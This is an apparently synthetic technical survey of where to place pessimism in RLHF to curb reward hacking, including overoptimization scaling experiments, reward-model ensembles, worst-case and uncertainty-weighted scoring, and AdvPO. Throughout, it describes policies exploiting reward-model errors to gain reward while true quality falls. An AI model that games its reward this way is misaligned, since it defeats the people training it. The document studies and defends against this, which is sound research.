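# Where to place pessimism in RLHF to limit reward hacking: the reward model, the value critic, the policy or the data

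## Background: how RLHF goes wrong and where caution can be added

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they would pick, and the language model is then trained to earn high scores from the reward model. RLHF is now one of several stages in training chat models.

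The reward is only an estimate of what people want. Training pushes it up whether or not the answers improve, and past some point the answers usually get worse. This is reward hacking, which means gaining reward by exploiting errors in the reward. It is usually called specification gaming when the error is in a written rule, test or grader. One family of remedies, pessimism, replaces an estimate with a lower one wherever the data give it little support. Engineers can apply pessimism to the reward model, the value critic, the policy or the data, and the choice matters because reward errors come from different sources.

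### From comparisons to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the basic pipeline into three steps. First, a pretrained language model learns to follow instructions by imitating example answers. Next, people compare answers, and a reward model learns from their choices. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that established the early recipe, used roughly 10,000 examples for the imitation step, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

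Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model of preference. It gives every item a positive strength p, and the probability that a judge picks item i over item j is pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as p = eʳ turns this into

P(i beats j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The reward model outputs a score r(x, y) for a prompt x and a reply y, usually from a small extra layer that reads the network's internal state at the last token. Training minimizes −log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)), averaged over the pairs. This loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to all of them doesn't change it. It also includes only replies that somebody compared. Those replies, and others close to them, make up the reward model's support. Outside the support, the score is an extrapolation not checked against any human choice.

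In the reinforcement learning step the language model goes by the name of policy, since it defines a probability distribution π over replies to each prompt. The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen copy from before this step. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The reward model's score r is the proxy reward. The other term, the KL penalty, discourages the policy from moving away from the reference policy, with a strength set by the coefficient β. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over replies from the trained policy. It is large when the policy often gives replies that the reference policy almost never gives.

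Each training update multiplies the direction in parameter space that makes a token more likely by a number called the advantage, which measures how much better that token or reply scores than the policy's average. The token becomes more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the classic algorithm for this step, estimates the average with a value critic, a network that predicts future reward from a partly written reply. In an example from Lambert, the critic predicts a reward of 0.45 near the start of a reply that ends up receiving 0.73, so the early token gets an advantage of +0.28. Many implementations instead compare the critic's predictions just before and just after a token. If the critic overestimates the state after the token, the token looks better than it is, even if the reward model scores the finished reply correctly.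 Errors in either the reward model or the critic can therefore mislead PPO training.

Some current systems lack a critic or a KL penalty. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), popular for training reasoning models, has no critic. Instead, it samples several replies to the same prompt and compares each reply's score with the group's mean and spread. Lambert also reports that many reasoning runs, where rewards are based on checkable answers, switch off the KL penalty.

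### Why maximizing an estimate picks out its overestimates

Decision analysts knew about the underlying problem long before language models. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that whoever picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their example, which the online entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, which is entirely noise. Choosing the highest estimate creates the bias because overestimated options are more likely to be chosen.

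More options make this problem worse, and a language model has an astronomical number of possible replies. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) calls the problem the winner's curse and describes it for any procedure that fits a model of an objective and then optimizes against that model. Good average accuracy does not prevent it. In an example from *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026), analysts fit a straight line to data that cover all treatment levels evenly. The line predicts well on average, but its highest prediction is at the highest treatment level, where the true outcome is zero. Averages over the original data hide this error because they include every level, while optimization selects the one where the fit is bad.

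*Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) studies how the amount of data matters in a bandit problem, which has a fixed list of options and a noisy reward estimate for each. With unlimited data, the standard estimate converges to the true reward. With finite data, strong enough optimization selects the option that looks best in the sample, and the true reward rises and then falls as optimization continues.

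### The gold-model experiments

Measuring this in a language model requires a true reward, and human labels cost too much to collect in the numbers needed to fit a curve. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score they called the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the reply with the higher gold reward as the winner. They held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimized a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked the gold reward, which was not used in that optimization.

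They optimized with PPO, setting the KL penalty to zero in the main runs, and with best-of-n, which draws n replies and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. Best-of-n leaves the policy's parameters unchanged. They calculated its distance from the reference policy as log n − (n − 1)/n, which *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) more carefully treats as an upper bound on the KL divergence.

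Write d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for two constants, fitted separately for each method. The gold reward R, counted from zero at the reference policy, followed

best-of-n: R = d (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (a − b·log d).

The constant a sets the early gain, and b sets the size of the term that eventually reverses it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), with a height of a²/(4b), and the gain returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and turns down more gently. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats of KL (nats are the unit when KL is computed with natural logarithms). They then tested it up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, where it predicted the gold reward well. They had no such test for the reinforcement learning formula when they chose it, and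 they doubt that it holds near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Overoptimization is the stage when the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls. This pattern is less clear on single prompts than in averages. When the policy was asked "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy reward model scored "A sponge" highest among 10 replies, and that reply had a gold reward of 0.48. Among 100 replies, the top-scoring one was a sentence about a tornado, with a much higher proxy reward but a gold reward of −0.34. Among 30,000 replies, it was a definition of a pothole, and the gold reward rose back to 0.55.

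Ordinary noise cannot explain the fall in gold reward. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent normal noise, then each extra point of proxy reward adds, on average, Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)) points of gold reward. With equal variances that is half a point. The gain is never negative, so the gold reward should keep rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to replies outside the proxy's training distribution, where its score no longer tracks quality. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Pessimism does little against errors that are equally likely everywhere, but it can help a lot when errors are concentrated where data are sparse.

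Larger proxies were more robust to optimization. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, the same value of a fit all sizes, and only the drag b shrank as the proxy grew. Policy size mattered surprisingly little. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

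More data also helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, the proxies barely beat chance, and training on the same comparisons four times gave none of the benefit of new ones. Gao and colleagues found no clean scaling law for data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studied the question again with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward grew roughly as √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the results are also consistent with log M, but they clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. Either way, the returns are small. Multiplying the comparisons by 500, the full range of the experiment, raises √log M by about 40%. The paper's theory, which assumes normally distributed rewards, also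 implies that the KL divergence worth allowing grows only with the logarithm of the data.

The standard safeguard is a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's coefficient, β, the gold reward at a given distance from the starting point stayed the same, though penalized runs had a higher proxy reward. A higher β made the run settle earlier on the same curve of gold reward against distance, an effect they call "akin to early stopping". They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

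The method's obvious weakness is that a gold model is not a person. The experiments leave out every way in which human labels depart from what people want, and two reward models may share mistakes that a human would not make. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy, to imitate preferences too complex for the proxy to capture. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) pairs proxies of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters with an 8-billion-parameter gold model, and uses GPT-4.1 Nano as the gold judge for proxies of around 3 billion. The rise and fall in gold score is robust, and appears even when the reward comes from a written checklist. In a medical run in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy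 score climbed to 72%.

### Slowing and preventing

A remedy slows reward hacking if the gold reward peaks later or higher but still falls as optimization continues, and prevents it if the gold reward does not fall. The evidence for prevention can be a theorem under stated assumptions or, more weakly, an experiment in which the gold reward did not fall over the range tested. An experimental claim should always state that range, because a curve that is level up to n = 1,000 may well turn down before n = 60,000.

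Retraining the reward model during the run slows reward hacking but doesn't stop it. If a team retrains k times on fresh comparisons, at equal distances, and the constants a and b stay the same each time, the curve of Gao and colleagues becomes R = d (a − b·log d + b·log k). Its peak is k times farther out and k times higher, and beyond the peak it falls as before. In practice, retraining helps less than the formula predicts, because the gains shrink from round to round, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

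Lambert doubts that overoptimization can be prevented at all, calling it "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF because the reward is itself a learned model. Any theorem showing that it can be prevented must assume something about the reward model's errors, and most of the debate over such theorems is about whether that assumption holds for real reward models.

### Four replies to one prompt

An invented example helps distinguish the kinds of error. One prompt has four possible replies, and a team has trained an ensemble of five reward models. All five are trained for the same task, and the team uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty.

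| Reply | Reference probability | Scores from models 1 to 5 | Mean score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (plain) | 0.745 | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B (better) | 0.25 | 2.0, 1.6, 1.8, 2.2, 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| C (fools three models) | 0.004 | 4, 4, 4, −1, −1 | 2.0 | −1 |
| D (fools all five) | 0.001 | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | −1 |

B is the reply we want, but model 1 ranks C highest, and the mean of the five models' scores ranks D highest. Model 1 would still pass an ordinary check, because its scores correlate with the true reward at 0.68 over replies drawn from the reference policy. The correlation is this high because C and D together turn up only once in 200 draws. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example with three outputs, where a bad one with a baseline probability of 0.02 gets the highest reward.

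Best-of-n with model 1 shows the same pattern as the gold-model curve, with true reward rising and then falling as n grows. A single draw has an average true reward of 1.19. The best of 10 averages 1.62, because B is nearly always in the sample and C and D usually are not. The average falls to 0.70 at n = 100 and −0.98 at n = 1,000. Ranking by the mean score gives the same figures, because C and D are equally bad and both still outrank B.

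### Lower bounds, and four places to put them

Most forms of pessimism descend from one idea, the lower confidence bound. Suppose that every reply y has an estimated reward r̂(y) and a margin u(y), and that the true reward r(y) is never farther than u(y) from the estimate. Choose the reply ŷ with the highest value of r̂ − u, and compare it with any other reply y*:

r(ŷ) ≥ r̂(ŷ) − u(ŷ) ≥ r̂(y*) − u(y*) ≥ r(y*) − 2u(y*).

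The chosen reply falls short of y* by at most twice the margin at y*, however wrong the estimates are elsewhere, as long as each margin bounds the error in its estimate. Choosing the highest r̂ instead guarantees only r(ŷ) ≥ r(y*) − u(y*) − u(ŷ), and u(ŷ) can be very large because maximization favors replies with large upward errors. Pessimism can therefore work when the data cover one good reply well, even if they cover bad replies poorly. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved a result of this kind for preference data in 2023. As Aouad and colleagues summarize it, a policy trained on the plain estimate can fail where a pessimistic one succeeds, if the data meet a coverage condition.

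Pessimism is not the only remedy in principle. Aouad and colleagues show that if r̂ were the exact average of the true reward given all the data, no policy chosen from those data would earn less on average than r̂ predicts. Nobody can compute that average for a language model's reward, so a cruder correction is needed. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) describes the common one, which is to measure the uncertainty of each reply's score, for instance as the variance across an ensemble, and subtract a penalty for it before optimizing.

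The guarantee then depends on whether the margins are wide enough. The five scores for C range from −1 to 4, so a margin based on their disagreement is wide and rules C out. The scores for D are within 0.2 of one another but about 4 above the true value, so any margin based on their spread is far too small and the guarantee fails.

A team that lowers the reward model's score therefore assumes that the errors occur where training data are sparse, and that it can compute a signal to identify those areas. This approach works for C but not for D.

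Adding caution to the value critic lowers the forecasts it makes partway through a reply. This approach assumes that much of the damage comes from the critic overrating half-written replies unlike those it learned from. It does not help when the reward model has misjudged a finished reply, because even a perfectly accurate critic would forecast 3.0 for D.

Pessimism in the policy leaves the scores unchanged but limits how far the policy can go to increase them, through a KL penalty or a rule that stops short of maximizing them. It assumes that the errors lie among replies the reference policy seldom gives, which is true of both C and D, however the ensemble scores them. The drawback is that this approach treats a rare, brilliant reply the same as rare nonsense.

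Changing the data means adding, removing or reweighting comparisons before the reward model learns from them. People who take this approach expect the reward model's errors to come from gaps and faults in the data that they can find before the policy exploits them. A few comparisons in which B beats D would lower D's score in all five models. But the reference policy produces D once in a thousand replies, so a team that samples a few dozen per prompt will rarely see it.

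## The reward model as the place for caution: ensembles and lower bounds

The argument for putting pessimism in the reward model is that the error enters there. During reinforcement learning, everything the policy learns about human preferences comes from one number per reply. If that number is too high for a bad reply, even a perfect critic and a perfect training algorithm will make the bad reply more common. A team that corrects the number can leave the rest of the pipeline unchanged, because best-of-n, PPO and GRPO all work with a lowered score in place of the original.

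Correcting the score can also catch errors that a KL penalty misses at first. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* that the KL penalty is weak, or even negative, for a bad reply that the policy still rarely gives. Training subtracts β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) from the score of each sampled reply. Take reply C from the earlier example, which the reference policy gives four times in a thousand and which model 1 scores at 4. When training first samples C, the policy has barely moved, so the KL penalty is about zero and the update uses almost the full score of 4. The KL penalty becomes large only once C is common, whereas a penalty for the reward model's uncertainty applies from the first sample.

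### Three ways to combine the scores

Most of this work uses an ensemble of k reward models, with scores r₁ to r_k for each reply. Coste and colleagues, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the scores into one reward:

mean: r̄ = (1/k) Σ rᵢ

worst-case optimization (WCO): the lowest of the rᵢ

uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO): r̄ − λ · (1/k) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)²

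Taking the mean of the ensemble's scores is not pessimistic, since one model with a wildly high score can still pull it up. Worst-case optimization (WCO) has no parameters to tune. Uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO) penalizes disagreement, measured as the variance of the scores, and the weight λ sets the strength of the penalty.

WCO guarantees a lower bound on the true reward if, for every reply, at least one model in the ensemble does not overrate it. The lowest score then never exceeds the true reward, so raising that score raises the bound. The true reward can still fall toward the bound, but not below it.

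Here is what the rules do with the four replies, using λ = 0.5 for UWO.

| Reply | True reward | Mean | WCO | UWO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (plain) | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| B (better) | 1.8 | 1.90 | 1.6 | 1.88 |
| C (fools three models) | −1 | 2.00 | −1.0 | −1.00 |
| D (fools all five) | −1 | 3.00 | 2.9 | 3.00 |

Both pessimistic rules move C from second place to last. C's scores have a variance of 6, so UWO gives it 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1. But both rules still pick D. A larger λ makes this slightly worse by widening D's lead over B, because the five models disagree less about D (variance 0.004) than about B (variance 0.04).

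WCO and UWO also need the models' scores to be on a common scale, which Bradley–Terry training does not provide because it fixes only the differences between scores. If model 1 scored every reply 10 points lower, its score would be the lowest for all four replies, so WCO would use its ranking and rank C first. To avoid this, Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, first shift and rescale each model's scores using data held out from the optimization. They warn that this may not remove offsets that vary from prompt to prompt.

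### One formula behind the three rules

WCO and UWO began as rules of thumb. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive both from a single idea. They treat a reply's reward as uncertain, with a probability distribution p over its possible values. For an ensemble, p gives each member's score a probability of 1/k. An imaginary adversary may replace p with a less favorable distribution Q, but has to pay β · KL(Q ‖ p) for the change. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

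r̃ = minimum over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }.

To solve this, let Z = E_p[exp(−r/β)] and define Q*(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β) / Z, which is p with extra weight on low rewards. Writing out the KL divergences shows that

E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) = β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log Z.

Only the first term on the right depends on Q. It is never negative, and it is zero when Q = Q*. The minimum is therefore

r̃ = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

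If β is very large, the adversary cannot afford to change p, and r̃ becomes the mean. If β is close to zero, changes cost almost nothing, all the weight moves to the lowest score, and r̃ becomes WCO. Between these limits, expanding in powers of 1/β gives

r̃ = mean − variance/(2β) + (third central moment)/(6β²) − …

Stopping after the variance term gives UWO with λ = 1/(2β). If p is normal, all later terms are zero and UWO is exact.

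The β in this formula controls how strongly the adversary is penalized for its changes. Hahami and colleagues set it equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty for simplicity, although they note that the two have different roles and need not match. They present the resulting λ = 1/(2β) as a principled default that avoids tuning λ separately.

That default looks risky when β is small compared with the spread of the scores. At β = 0.1, the exact formula gives C a reward of −0.91, while UWO with the matching λ of 5 gives −28, although no model scored C below −1. This does no harm in C's case, since C should lose anyway, but it can when the reply is good. If a fifth reply gets scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 5, UWO values it at 1.88 even with λ = 0.5. That is the same as B and below all of the reply's own scores, because the variance penalizes an unusually high score just as it would a low one. The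 exact formula, at the matching β of 1, gives 2.21.

The default λ is also much larger than the value used in past work. In the PPO experiments of Coste and colleagues, a KL coefficient of 0.01 worked well, and they used λ = 0.1 when tracking disagreement. The default for β = 0.01 would be λ = 50. At that weight, UWO scores plain reply A (0.8) above better reply B (−0.1) only because the models disagree slightly more about B. The exact formula keeps B ahead, at 1.62 against 0.92.

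Hahami and colleagues still recommend the version with only the mean and variance, because a handful of scores gives very poor estimates of the later terms. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of √(2/(k − 1)) for normally distributed scores, or about 71% with five members. Reducing that to 20% would take 51 members. Optimization is likely to make the variance estimate worse through the same optimizer's curse, since searching for high values of UWO favors replies on which the five models agree by chance.

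The same paper shows that pessimism comes from deciding to guard against the worst case and does not follow from probability theory alone. A standard Bayesian treatment of the uncertain reward gives β log E_p[exp(r/β)], which has the opposite signs to the pessimistic version and so rewards uncertainty. At β = 1 it raises C to 3.49.

### The 2023 experiments

Coste and colleagues ran the first study of ensembles as a remedy for overoptimization in language models. They followed the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues, with a policy of 1.4 billion parameters, proxy reward models of 7 million to 1.3 billion and a gold model of 7 billion. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same data with the same settings but different random seeds. The seed determined the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the data. Because human annotators often disagree, they also ran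 a version with 25% of the preference labels flipped.

The best-of-n experiments went up to n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats of KL. With proxies of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final gold reward over the average single model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The gold reward did not fall with WCO or UWO, so both prevented overoptimization in this range, though Gao and colleagues went up to n = 60,000. Not all of the gain came from pessimism, because the plain mean also beat single models. The mean overoptimized only when the labels were noisy.

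PPO was a harder test, because without a KL penalty WCO and UWO reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented overoptimization over 3,000 training steps without noticeably lowering the gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward.

The four replies suggest why the two remedies work well together. The policy that exactly maximizes reward minus the KL penalty gives each reply a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). If model 1 supplies the reward, C becomes more likely than B once β drops below 0.48. With UWO, C no longer overtakes B, and D does so only when β drops below 0.20. The ensemble counters errors that its members don't share. A weaker KL penalty can then limit the replies that all members overrate, provided those replies are rare under π_ref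 and not too badly overrated.

Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five reward models disagreed during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy maximized the mean, but only about 20% under UWO. This supports the proposed mechanism, in which a policy that maximizes the mean moves toward replies on which the models disagree. Ensembles of four or five models did clearly better than ensembles of three, with little difference between four and five. Ensembles still helped when the reward models were nearly as large as the policy.

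These results are probably close to a best case, because random label flips add noise without pushing all five models toward the same error. Human mistakes are more systematic. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) notes that tired or confused annotators fall back on simple cues such as length, bullet points and politeness, and every model trained on their labels can learn to favor those cues. Later tests have also been less favorable to UWO.

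### Does adding members lead to the truth?

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a convergence theorem for ensembles. It concerns the policy that exactly maximizes the average score of n reward models minus a KL penalty. The theorem assumes that the models come independently from the same training procedure, that all scores are bounded, and that, for every reply, the average score over all models the procedure could produce equals the true reward. As n grows, the policy's expected true reward then approaches what the same optimization would achieve with the true reward itself, at a rate of n^(−1/2). Halving the bound on the shortfall takes four times as many models.

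The proof first shows that the shortfall is at most a constant times the product of the true reward's standard deviation and the averaged score's root-mean-square error, both measured over the reference policy's replies. It then uses the fact that averaging n independent errors with mean zero divides their root-mean-square size by √n.

The theorem's assumptions rule out errors that all members share. If the training procedure tends to produce models that score D at about 3 when its true reward is −1, the average of a thousand such models will also be about 3. Monteiro Paes and colleagues list this as a limitation and leave systematic bias to future work.

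Even when its assumptions hold, the theorem does not show that ensembles prevent reward hacking. It holds β fixed while the number of models grows, whereas overoptimization appears when the number of models is fixed and optimization gets stronger. The constant in the bound depends on β, and another result in the paper shows that the effect of reward errors grows exponentially as β falls. In the four-reply example, the mean of the five scores has a root-mean-square error of only 0.23 over the reference policy's replies. Yet at β = 0.1, the policy optimized for this mean gives reply D more than 99% of the time. The theorem is also about the plain mean, so it does not support WCO or UWO.

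Afrin and Shihab work out what averaging achieves when errors partly overlap. If each of k models has error variance σ², and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ, then the error variance of their mean is

σ² · (1/k + ρ(k − 1)/k).

With ρ = 0 this shrinks toward zero as k grows, as the convergence theorem requires. Otherwise it levels off at ρσ². In their tests, four evaluators were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. That implies a ρ of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of similar evaluators would be equivalent to only 1.8. The true ρ may be smaller, because they measured errors against another learned model, and any mistake by that model looks like an error shared by all four evaluators.

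In a separate test, five evaluators scored 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school math problems. Selecting answers by the mean score gave a correct answer on 12 problems, while selecting by the minimum score or with an uncertainty penalty gave 13 each. The model writing the answers was right only 3% of the time, so this test could easily have missed a modest advantage for pessimism. Using five evaluators did lead to better choices than using one.

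Shared errors also matter during training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained on the average verdict of four models from different families, but by the end its reward was rising while its accuracy on math problems was falling.

### Cheaper ensembles

A full ensemble multiplies the compute and memory that the reward model needs, because a team has to train every member, keep it in memory and run it on every reply. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, measured the latency of a four-member ensemble at 4.04 times that of a single model. Several designs need less compute and memory because the members share most of their parameters, but sharing tends to make the members more alike, and lower bounds depend on disagreement between them.

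*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares three ensemble designs. In the table, M is the number of parameters in the main network, L the number in the final layer that outputs the score, and A the number in a low-rank adapter (LoRA). An adapter keeps the network's large weight matrices fixed and adds to each the product of two thin matrices, which take little compute to train.

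| Design | Parameters for k members |
|---|---|
| Separate models | k(M + L) |
| Shared network, separate final layers | M + kL |
| Shared network, separate adapters and final layers | M + kL + kA |

Separate final layers on a shared network add almost no computation or memory. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, put three of them on one network of 1.3 billion parameters and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. In PPO, this gave a gold reward similar to that of three separate models, with less memory and one pass over the training data instead of three. Because all three layers use the same internal representation of a reply, they are all likely to overrate a bad reply that the shared network represents much like a good one. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge earlier work by Gleave and Irving, in which the uncertainty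 from this design was only weakly related to the model's errors. They suggest that the results may differ because the earlier work used summarization and theirs used more open-ended questions.

Adapters let each ensemble member change the shared network a little. Zhang and colleagues tested three-member ensembles built on a 7-billion-parameter model. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, PPO scored 4.35 with adapters and 4.20 with separate final layers. Each score had a reported uncertainty of about 0.1, so the difference could be chance. They didn't have enough memory to run three separate models in PPO. Training only the adapters worked badly because the underlying network had never learned to predict rewards. They therefore trained the whole shared network on part of the preference data first, so the members had much of their learning in common before they began to differ.

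Zhai and colleagues found that the members of ordinary adapter ensembles were too similar to give useful uncertainty estimates. Disagreement rose quickly as the policy moved from 0 to 50 nats from the reference policy, so it could not separate good replies in that range from the overoptimized ones that appeared between about 50 and 100. They therefore rewarded differences between members during training. To measure these differences, they stacked the members' adapter matrices into one matrix and considered its rank, the number of independent directions among its rows. The rank is no higher than a single adapter's if the members are identical, and it rises as they diverge. Because rank is hard to optimize directly, they approximated it with the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. With this change, disagreement grew steadily as the policy moved away from the reference policy.

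Even with these more varied members, training on the mean score led to clear overoptimization in a summarization task. Subtracting a multiple of the scores' standard deviation, alongside a KL penalty, removed it over the range tested. But Zhang and colleagues found that a similar penalty did about as well as the mean. Their training did not encourage variety among the members, and their best-of-n runs stopped at n = 200, where there may have been little overoptimization to prevent. However, computing the nuclear norm to encourage variety adds training time, and Zhai and colleagues warn that the penalty can keep the policy from good replies that lie only slightly outside the data.

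A simpler way to keep ensemble members different may be to train their shared and separate parts at different learning rates. *POETS* (2026) does this for an ensemble of policies with a shared network and separate adapters. With a well-chosen learning rate for the adapters, the policies became almost as different as the measure allows within the first 5% of training, then slowly converged. Nobody has shown that this works as well for reward models.

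Merging turns the ensemble back into a single model. Ramé and colleagues train several reward models from the same pretrained network and average their weights. They found that mixing the weights of two such models in any proportion gave a model at least as accurate as the average of their accuracies in the same proportion. This works only if the models share their pretraining and stay fairly close together, which limits their variety. Within that limit, they varied the models by using different data orders, learning rates and dropout rates, and by starting from different checkpoints of the same earlier training run. The merged model takes no more compute to run than one reward model. It also memorizes fewer wrong labels than an ensemble that averages scores, because each model tends to memorize wrong labels differently.

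A policy trained against the merged model won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained against a single reward model. Averaging more models raised the peak reward, as measured by a stand-in for true quality, and delayed its collapse, but that reward still fell eventually. Merging therefore slows reward hacking. However, a merged model produces only one score, so it can't be made pessimistic by subtracting a penalty for disagreement between models or by taking the lowest score among them.

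Fu and Xue merge parts of a network instead of whole models. They make eight copies of its feed-forward layers, train the copies to specialize, and use learned weights to combine them into a single reward model. Training took about twice as long as for an ordinary reward model, versus four times as long for an ensemble of four, and the merged model ran as fast as an ordinary one. In PPO with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, their best versions generally reached higher gold scores than weight averaging or ensembles using the mean, WCO or UWO. The gold score still declined after its peak but ended well above the score reached with an ordinary reward model.

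## The reward model as the place for caution: one model that knows or learns its limits

An ensemble detects uncertainty through disagreement, so it misses errors that its members share. A single reward model has no disagreement to use, so most proposals instead measure how far the network's internal representation of a reply is from those of familiar replies. Another approach trains the reward model to give lower scores to the replies it would otherwise pick, without measuring uncertainty.

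### Distance from the training data

A reward model's network turns a reply into a long list of numbers, the feature vector z. The final layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, giving the score r = wᵀz. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* presents AdvPO, a method that assumes the features are sound and measures how well the preference data determine the weights w. The reasoning is that pretraining on vast amounts of text produces features that generalize, while the weights depend entirely on a limited set of comparisons.

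To measure this, AdvPO adds up zzᵀ over every reply in the preference data, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix, to get a matrix M. The uncertainty of a reply is then

u(y) = b √(zᵀ M⁻¹ z),

where b sets the confidence level. Suppose there are only two features, and the data contain 100 replies with z = (1, 0) and one with z = (0, 1). A new reply of the common kind has an uncertainty of about 0.1b, and one of the rare kind about b. The matrix M⁻¹ needs computing only once, so this costs far less during training than running several reward models.

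A theorem in the paper shows that, for an infinitely wide network, the score is within u(y) plus a constant of the true reward with high probability. AdvPO drops the constant because it is the same for every reply. This doesn't change how replies rank by uncertainty, but it means that r − u is not a guaranteed lower bound on the true reward. The measure also misses errors in the network's features. If the network represents reply D from the earlier example much like an ordinary good reply, D gets a small u and keeps its high score.

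AdvPO doesn't subtract u from each reply's score. It looks for the single set of weights, among all those the data leave plausible, that is worst for the policy as a whole. Let g be the policy's average feature vector minus the average for a set of acceptable reference replies, such as human-written ones. The plausible weights are those with (w − ŵ)ᵀM(w − ŵ) ≤ b², where ŵ is the trained estimate. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the lowest possible advantage over the reference replies is

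minimum of wᵀg = ŵᵀg − b √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g).

The policy maximizes this quantity minus the usual KL penalty. Judging the average is less pessimistic than judging each reply, because one set of weights has to account for all the errors. Suppose two replies have features (1, 2) and (1, −2), b = 1, and M is the identity matrix. Each reply has an uncertainty of 2.24. A policy that gives each reply half the time has average features (1, 0) and an uncertainty of 1, because no plausible set of weights makes both replies as bad as they could be separately.

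In a test with a 13-billion-parameter gold model and 7-billion-parameter proxies, u rose along with the gap between proxy and gold reward. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models tracked the gap less well on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts to summarize, and using five models did not fix this. Ordinary PPO overoptimized on both TL;DR and Anthropic HH, a set of helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. AdvPO kept the gold reward high, but its policies also stayed close to the reference policy. The curves therefore show that the penalty restrains the policy, but they don't show how reliable the penalized score is farther from the reference policy.

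The paper then compared policies trained on real human preferences, using GPT-4 together with human labelers as judges.

| AdvPO against | Anthropic HH: win / tie / lose (%) | TL;DR: win / tie / lose (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31 / 49 / 20 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| PPO with reference replies | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| Same uncertainty, subtracted reply by reply | 36 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |
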